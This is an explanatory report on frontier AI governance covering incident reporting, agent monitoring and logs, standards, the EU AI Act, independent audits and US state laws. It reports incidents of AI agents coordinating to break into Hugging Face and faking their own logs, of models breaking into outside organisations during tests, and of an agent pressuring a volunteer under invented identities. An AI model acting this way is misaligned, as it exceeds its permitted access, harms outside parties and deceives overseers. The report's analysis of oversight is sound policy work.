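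The public knows little about filings so far. Mission Local reports that at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency services office said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The office's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due a year later. If California's summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred, none met the reporting threshold or companies failed to report them.

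Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill in December 2026 that would lower the law's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which the lower threshold alone would not have covered because nobody was injured.

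### Identifying agents and logging their actions

AI agents are harder to monitor than human users because an agent may visit hundreds of websites without its owner watching, and the websites' operators may not know who sent it. Goemans and colleagues treat the governance of agents, including how people delegate to them and how agents interact, as a separate task from governing models. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed making agents more visible through agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

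An identifier could be a signed label that an agent presents when it uses a service, naming the underlying model and a company accountable for the agent. A website could then limit what the agent may do, or contact the company if it misbehaves. Such a label would have helped the volunteer whom an agent pressured under several invented identities during the AI Security Institute's tests. Criminals won't label their agents honestly, so identifiers work best where services refuse or restrict unlabelled agents. But people who browse anonymously for good reasons may then have to prove that they aren't software. A label that stays the same everywhere also lets websites track an agent's owner.

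An activity log records what an agent did, including the tools it used and the results, along with its instructions and permissions. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, so investigators needed to know which agent had done what. The agents had also faked parts of their logs, according to Mission Local's report on METR's investigation. The log therefore has to come from a separate system that the agents can't write to, and a person or another program has to read it promptly. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents, accusing the company of lacking the necessary "safeguards and monitoring" (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

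### What monitoring cannot see

A developer sees only the use that passes through its own systems, so an attacker can hide a job by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces and sending them to different companies. Some harms also don't appear in any single conversation. Goemans and colleagues give the example of AI agents in financial markets, whose reactions to one another could escalate into a crisis even if each agent did what its owner wanted.

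Open-weight models are the largest gap in monitoring. When someone downloads the weights and runs them on their own computer, the developer cannot screen their use, close their account or make them install later fixes. Better monitoring of hosted models may push some attackers towards open-weight models, and they can partly compensate for these models' lower ability by using more computing power, as Goemans and colleagues point out. A cloud company may notice who is renting its computers, but not necessarily what the model is doing.

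For these models, the first report of misuse will usually have to come from a victim or a security researcher. California's portal accepts reports from the public, but the law requires the emergency services office to review only those from frontier developers and permits it to review the rest.

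## Formal standards and the European code of practice

Each frontier developer still decides for itself which tests to run and what counts as a pass. A formal standard is a document in which companies, buyers and officials agree on common answers to these questions. Most standards are voluntary, but the European Union gives some of them legal force.

### From draft to certificate

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, write their AI standards in a joint committee. National standards bodies send experts, who revise a draft until they are close to consensus. The national bodies then vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

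ISO doesn't check whether anyone follows its standards. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, ideally one that a national authority has accredited. Auditors read the company's documents, then check that staff do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

The value of the certificate depends on what the standard covers:

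- A *process standard* covers how a company manages its work, such as who must assess the risks before a release.
- A *test-method standard* covers how to measure something, such as how many attempts and how much computing power a model gets on a hacking task.
- An *outcome standard* sets the result, such as a filter that blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that tells hospital staff what dose of a drug to give, and the company fully complies with a process standard. It has set a maximum error rate of 2%, tests the chatbot every month and reports the results to its directors. The latest test found an error rate of 1.6%, which means 800 wrong doses a day if the chatbot gives 50,000 answers. The auditors find every record in order, so the company still gets its certificate.

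An outcome standard that allowed one error in 10,000 would limit the company to five errors a day. If the company tested only common adult doses, the true error rate could be well above 1.6%. A test-method standard that required it to test children's doses as well would reveal this.

Outcome standards protect the public most directly, but nobody knows how to write them for the worst risks of frontier models. A hospital can count wrong doses, but no test can establish whether a model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Test methods also go out of date. If the length of cyber task a model can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 200-fold in the three years a committee spends on a standard. Process standards go out of date more slowly, and they have some use, since a company that never measured its error rate wouldn't know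 about the 800 wrong doses.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a process standard for organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess both the risks of its systems and their effects on people and society. It then chooses safeguards, audits itself, has senior managers review the results and corrects any problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

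The standard leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, which dangerous abilities to test for and how strong the safeguards must be. The organisation also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer should read the scope before relying on the certificate.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate for its management system. In 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. The auditors had examined the management system and had no duty to establish that a model would stay inside a test environment, so they did not necessarily make a mistake.

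The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is free and voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for it. It has four parts:

- *Govern*: decide who is responsible and which policies apply.
- *Map*: work out what a system is for and whom it could harm.
- *Measure*: test the system and track its risks.
- *Manage*: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them, if necessary by switching the system off.

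A companion document from 2024 lists 12 risks of generative AI, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and more than 200 suggested actions. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in developers' own safety frameworks, and adopting either document wouldn't fill it.

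### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The developer must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, explains that developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

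The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also:

- evaluate the model;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model against cyberattack.

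Computing thresholds can miss dangerous models that fall below them. A scientific panel of independent experts can partly make up for this by alerting the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to such models.

The Act's duties are short and general. A developer that reads only the Act won't learn how many tests are enough or what level of risk it may accept.

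### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies some of the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They finished in July 2025, after about ten months, which is much less time than ISO usually takes to write a standard. Two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers whose models pose a systemic risk.

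A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a deadline between those New York and California set for critical safety incidents.

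The company still defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, so the chapter is mostly a process standard. Unlike under a voluntary framework, a regulator reads the company's reasoning and can reject it.

As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Before the first list came out, Meta said it wouldn't sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Moonshot and DeepSeek, which release strong open-weight models, aren't on the list either.

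Signing the Code gives a company limited legal protection. The Commission has judged the Code adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether they keep to it. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a form of binding EU legislation. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act but must find another way to show that it meets them.

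### How a standard creates a presumption

A harmonised standard does give a company that presumption. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one, and for AI a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, does the writing. Experts join through their national standards bodies. After a public enquiry, and normally a formal vote, the European standards bodies publish the text. It gains its legal effect only when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

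From then on, the authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, so authorities who think the company has broken the law have to show it. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*.

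EN 18286, the first standard approved under the Act, covers quality management and is meant mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. The Commission published the standard's reference in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a recruitment company that follows EN 18286 can expect the authorities to accept its quality management system. But the company gets no presumption that its software is accurate, so it can't use the certificate to excuse a bad product as easily as the chatbot company could.

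Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models. But the standards JTC 21 has been drafting concern high-risk systems, according to a presentation from the Council of the European Union (2025). Frontier developers therefore have only the Code to follow for now.

### The dates and powers now in force

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the dates for general-purpose models alone.

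| Rules | Apply from | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | new rule |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
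| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission can now demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models, and require it to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million.

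The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. Officials or independent experts can get access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and their access can match or exceed that of the developer's own staff. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare for them next time. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

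The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most products that a developer builds on its own model. If a company defies an order about such a product, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That power would do little about open-weight models.

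The EU AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at outside organisations, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies. One difficulty is that the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, while the break-ins happened during tests. If the doubters are right, some of the most dangerous uses of a model fall outside the Act until the developer puts the model on the EU market.

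Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but gives no number.

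### What standards save and what they cost

Standards save companies from negotiating the same questions repeatedly. If 50 hospitals each review 20 AI suppliers, they carry out 1,000 reviews, but 20 audits can replace most of that work if the hospitals all trust the same certificate. Suppliers can also learn from a shared standard what to build before they meet their first customer, and they can use a harmonised standard in all 27 EU countries. Companies that sell globally save less, because EN 18286 is separate from ISO/IEC 42001 and they may need both.

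The main drawback so far has been delay. The European standards were due in August 2025 but slipped to 2026, as Adam Leon Smith reported in a newsletter. The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, by 16 months for uses such as recruitment. If companies need standards to comply, the people who write the standards have some control over when the law begins to apply.

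CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 by speeding up the work. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reports. Their concern is reasonable, because companies could gain a legal presumption from a text with known, uncorrected faults. But a delay leaves the public without the rules altogether, so the fast track seems worth the risk if the next version follows quickly.

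Large companies can most easily afford to send staff to years of committee meetings. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. Digital trade associations also lobbied over the Code, urging the Commission in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025) to make it "balanced, effective and pragmatic". Committees do need people who know how the systems work, and the consumer group ANEC says it helped with EN 18286 from the start. Industry influence is most dangerous in a harmonised standard, because a weak requirement there can protect a company from the regulator.

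Small firms also pay more relative to their size. If preparing for a certificate costs €50,000, that is 5% of revenue for a firm that earns €1 million a year and 0.005% for one that earns €1 billion. Brundage points out that many technical standards are behind paywalls, so even reading the rules can cost money. The Omnibus lets smaller firms use simpler documentation for high-risk systems and scale their quality management to their size. It also gives them priority access to the AI Office's planned regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out systems under supervision.

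### Evidence from ISO 9001

ISO 9001, a process standard for quality management, is old enough for researchers to have studied its effects. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel analysed nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. Without this comparison, any growth among adopters might only have shown that growing companies are more likely to seek certification.

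The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment, total payroll and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. Unusually good managers might both seek a certificate and run a company that grows, so part of the effect may come from good management. The gains in sales and survival are still consistent with certificates making it easier to win customers, and ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly do the same for AI companies.

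The study is much weaker evidence that certificates would make AI safer. Its closest measure of safety was injuries, which barely changed, although ISO 9001 isn't designed to prevent them. Injuries are also common enough to count across hundreds of companies. A matched comparison of frontier AI developers couldn't detect whether certification had prevented the harms that matter most, because there are only a dozen or so developers and those harms may be very rare.

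## Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their systems and practices against the relevant standards. This would be more demanding than the audit behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which doesn't have to establish that a company's models are as safe as it says.

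### What an audit adds

A company's published disclosures leave out some of the most important details, such as the weak points of its filters. Outside testers are more independent, but most get the same access as ordinary customers. They usually examine one model at one point in time and rarely learn how the company decides whether to release it.

A tester can assess a model correctly and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The company may run internal models with wider permissions than the public product. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them once an agent breaks the job into steps. A company with a well-protected product may also store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief can run the model without the protections.

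Testing OpenAI's public products would probably have given no warning of the break-in at Hugging Face, but an audit that covered internal use might have.

### One audit from start to finish

In the earlier biological example, a company's safeguards had to stop 99% of serious attempts to misuse its model. Suppose the company announces that its filters meet this target and hires an auditor to check. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow the procedure that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

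The contract covers the filters on the public chatbot and the decision to release it. It excludes theft of the weights, and the auditor will have to mention that exclusion in the report. The auditor uses the company's own safety framework as the standard. This framework sets the 99% threshold and requires a release committee to see the test results before any launch. Laws and industry practice could supply further criteria. The auditor also writes down in advance what counts as a "stopped" request, so that nobody can change the definition after seeing the results.

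The company gives the auditor high-volume access to the chatbot, a copy with the filters off, its test logs and the committee's minutes. The auditor interviews the staff who ran the tests and those who approved the launch, and goes to the company's premises to read the most sensitive documents. In return, the auditor agrees to keep the information confidential. The company promises not to look at the auditor's test questions or train on them, since it could otherwise raise the chatbot's score without improving the filters.

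The company's evidence is a test in which the filters stopped 994 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The auditor repeats a sample of the test and gets the same result, but notices that every request was a single message in English. The auditor then writes 500 new requests, some in other languages and some spread over long conversations, and 15 get through. If the filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests, about five of the 500 should have got through, and 15 or more would do so by chance in fewer than one audit in a thousand. The committee's minutes also show that it approved the launch two days before the test results arrived.

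The draft finding is that the filters stop about 97% of such requests and that the company broke its own release rule. In the earlier example, this would leave a yearly risk of about 0.3%, three times what the company accepts. The company may correct factual errors and record its objections, but it can't rewrite the conclusion. It may also fix the problem before publication, which it does here by retraining the filters. Only one of another 500 new requests then gets through, which is just enough to support the 99% claim with 95% confidence.

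The board receives the full report. The public gets a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Letting a company fix problems before the summary is published encourages it to cooperate and makes the product safer. But if an audit found faulty filters and a broken release rule, a summary that mentioned only the repaired filters would hide the broken rule, which may better indicate how the company will handle its next model.

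An audit's findings may no longer apply if, six weeks later, the company lets users upload documents that its filters don't scan. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and to expire when any of them changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they occur, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit, but auditing every small update would take up most of the auditors' time.

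Real audits have been narrower. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first. METR examined the company's method, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. It also read an unredacted version of a relevant document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Similar access later let METR question Anthropic's judgment on automated research, using figures that outsiders couldn't see.

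### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
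| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems in more depth; safety cases, decision records, past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, weights and training data; major decisions as they happen; records of computing use | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year |
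| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by separate teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could also report that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules. The hypothetical audit falls between these levels because it covers only one product but includes the committee's records.

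Interviews and incident records could matter a great deal in an audit. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An AAL-1 auditor examining a public model would probably not have heard of those warnings, but an AAL-2 auditor might have, by interviewing the right people.

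Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The top two levels are hard to reach mainly because an auditor has to know it has seen everything. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safeguard with a small change to the software. Accounting for all of a company's computing power would partly solve this. If a company has 100,000 chips and its declared projects account for 92% of their use, the other 8,000 chips' worth might be idle or might be training a secret model. Techniques for proving what a computation was for aren't yet ready for frontier models. Paying rewards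 to whistleblowers is much simpler and could begin now.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but it needs too much computing power to use on advanced AI models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the tester's questions, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

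An AAL-3 finding also has to remain true from day to day, which requires constant monitoring. Some of this monitoring needs no new technology. An auditor could work inside an AI company, just as the United States places resident inspectors in nuclear plants and examiners in its largest banks. AAL-4 would require far more, and is most clearly needed where the parties deeply distrust each other, as in a safety agreement between the United States and China.

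Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain from growing demand for audits, so some caution is warranted about how much auditing the paper recommends. There is less reason to doubt its account of the technical obstacles, which the authors have no incentive to exaggerate.

### Accreditation and oversight

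Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. To increase that number without lowering quality, they propose an accreditation programme. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add specialities such as biosecurity or information security. Researchers without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, who would take responsibility for the whole report. This would let auditors draw on universities, where many people already have the technical skills.

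Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could pay higher salaries than the government does. It would write auditing standards for the government to approve, have a second auditor repeat some audits, and fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Several governments would appoint its board members, many from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that no single interest could control it.

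This is a sensible design, but the threat to withdraw accreditation is weaker when there are few auditors. If only five firms can audit a frontier developer, expelling one might leave some developers with no auditor. Oversight also doesn't remove conflicts of interest, which have persisted in financial auditing since the PCAOB was created.

### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to please that client, even if the fee for the current audit is fixed. Brundage and colleagues would stop auditors from relying too heavily on any one client. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit, keep auditing separate from consulting, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

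A limit on the share of an auditor's fees that comes from any one client is hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%. An auditor that works only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%. About a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, so if each hired one auditor, only one such auditor could meet the limit. Auditors can also work for other kinds of company to stay below it, and developers can help by splitting an audit among specialists.

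Developers also control access to their models. An auditor that publishes an embarrassing finding may lose the chance to study the developer's next model. For a research nonprofit, that could be worse than losing the fee. Changing who pays won't solve this unless a law or a long-term contract also guarantees access.

The money could instead come from a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, or insurers, who lose money if an auditor understates a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The best-known evidence comes from factories in India.

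### The trial in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat has required audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, who sent pollution readings to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reformed system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and left the rest under the old one.

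The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of about $900. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average, often less than it cost to take the readings.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between about $700 and $1,050, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

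The engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors under that system reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59% above it. Many of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
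|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform made such false reports about 80% less likely, though the particle readings suggest that some auditors still cheated. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement can't be explained by better auditors joining it.

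About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the reformed group was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

### Would it work for AI?

The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would not. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI auditing differs from the trial in important ways.

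Gujarat's reform had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more wanted to join than were needed. Any of them could take the same readings. Frontier AI has far fewer auditors, and they specialise, so a random draw from all of them might assign an expert on deceptive models to judge protection against bioweapons. A regulator could instead draw the lead auditor at random from a short list of qualified firms. Even with only three firms on the list, a developer couldn't choose the most lenient one or dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

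The checks used in Gujarat would be harder to reproduce for AI audits. Engineers there could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody can measure the yearly chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. A second auditor can check narrower facts, such as how many dangerous requests a filter stops or whether a committee saw the test results, so it makes sense to pay auditors for accuracy on these. Paying them to agree about overall risk might only teach them to guess what their colleagues will write.

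The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that used the reports. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off power or water to about 10%. The EU has a regulator with comparable authority over AI developers, but elsewhere an honest report might lead only to bad publicity.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They expect the parts to depend on one another. If companies still choose their auditors, for instance, checks give auditors only weak incentives, because a reputation for leniency still brings them work. A government that adopted central payment alone therefore shouldn't expect results like Gujarat's. Central payment, a short list and repeat checks of measurable claims seem the most promising combination for AI, though nobody has tested it.

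### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the accord recommends that companies build strong internal controls, make a dedicated team responsible for them, appoint an external auditor to verify that the controls work, and form an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports and oversee repairs.

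The one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding", refers only vaguely to future laws. Basu reports that Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States will continue to let major developers regulate themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. SpaceX now represents xAI.

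| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

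The timetable leaves little time for a serious audit. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any internal minimum standards for the auditor to apply. A board that meets at the end of January could have an AAL-1 report at best, since AAL-2 takes months. Even the AAL-1 report may not be ready by then, because the auditor has no deadline.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the September text, the auditor verifies the company's controls, but in the December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, its role is to "monitor model safety", which could mean something closer to routine testing. The published commitments set no minimum for the auditor's qualifications, independence or access, and don't require a public summary. OpenAI already has four outside organisations assessing its models on its premises, but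 the deadlines don't specify whether hiring one of them would be enough.

Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Most of the likely auditors have reputations to protect, so they won't necessarily file false reports. But the accord includes none of the four changes that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful, and it states no penalty for missing a deadline. Illinois will go further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

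## Laws on disclosure, testing and the power to stop a release

Unlike the White House accord, a law can penalise a company that fails to act and can take the final decision on a release away from the company. The table lists the main legal tools, roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Tool | What triggers it | What the developer owes | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
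| Disclosure | Training a model above a set size | Reports on its models and on serious incidents | Officials and the public | A fine |
| Enforcing the company's own promises | The size of the model and of the company | A published safety framework that it follows | Government lawyers | A fine |
| Mandatory audit | The same, sometimes with a higher bar | Access for an outside auditor | The auditor, then officials | A fine |
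| Mandatory government testing | A plan to release a model above a set size | The model itself, before release | Government testers | Daily fines or a ban on sale |
| Duty of care | A foreseeable risk of severe harm | Reasonable steps to prevent it | A court or regulator, often after the event | Court orders, fines or damages |
| Licence | A plan to train or release a model | Proof of safety before going ahead | A regulator, before the event | Fines or loss of the licence |
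| Emergency shutdown | An official finding of imminent danger | An immediate stop | The government, subject to court review | Heavy daily fines or prosecution |

The order is only rough, because a government may never use an emergency power, while a licence requirement holds up every release. The two also place the burden of proof on different parties. A developer that needs a licence can't release a model until it has shown that the model is safe, whereas under an emergency power the release can go ahead until the government shows that the model is dangerous. Tests of frontier models often don't settle whether a model is safe, so in many cases the burden of proof will decide whether it is released.

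### Three state laws

American states have mostly chosen disclosure and testing. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the law as filling a void left by Congress.

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. These developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. These larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new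 version and explain the change within 30 days.

The law bans materially false statements about these risks and protects employees who work on them if they report a danger. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. Such a company probably worries more about bad publicity than about the California fine.

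In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces how the replacement became narrower. Early drafts let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but under the final text a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. This makes it harder for an official to extend the law without a vote, but the law will adapt slowly if the 10^26 threshold stops capturing the dangerous models.

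The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but the final version dropped that ban and copied much of California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must register with the state. Fines can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

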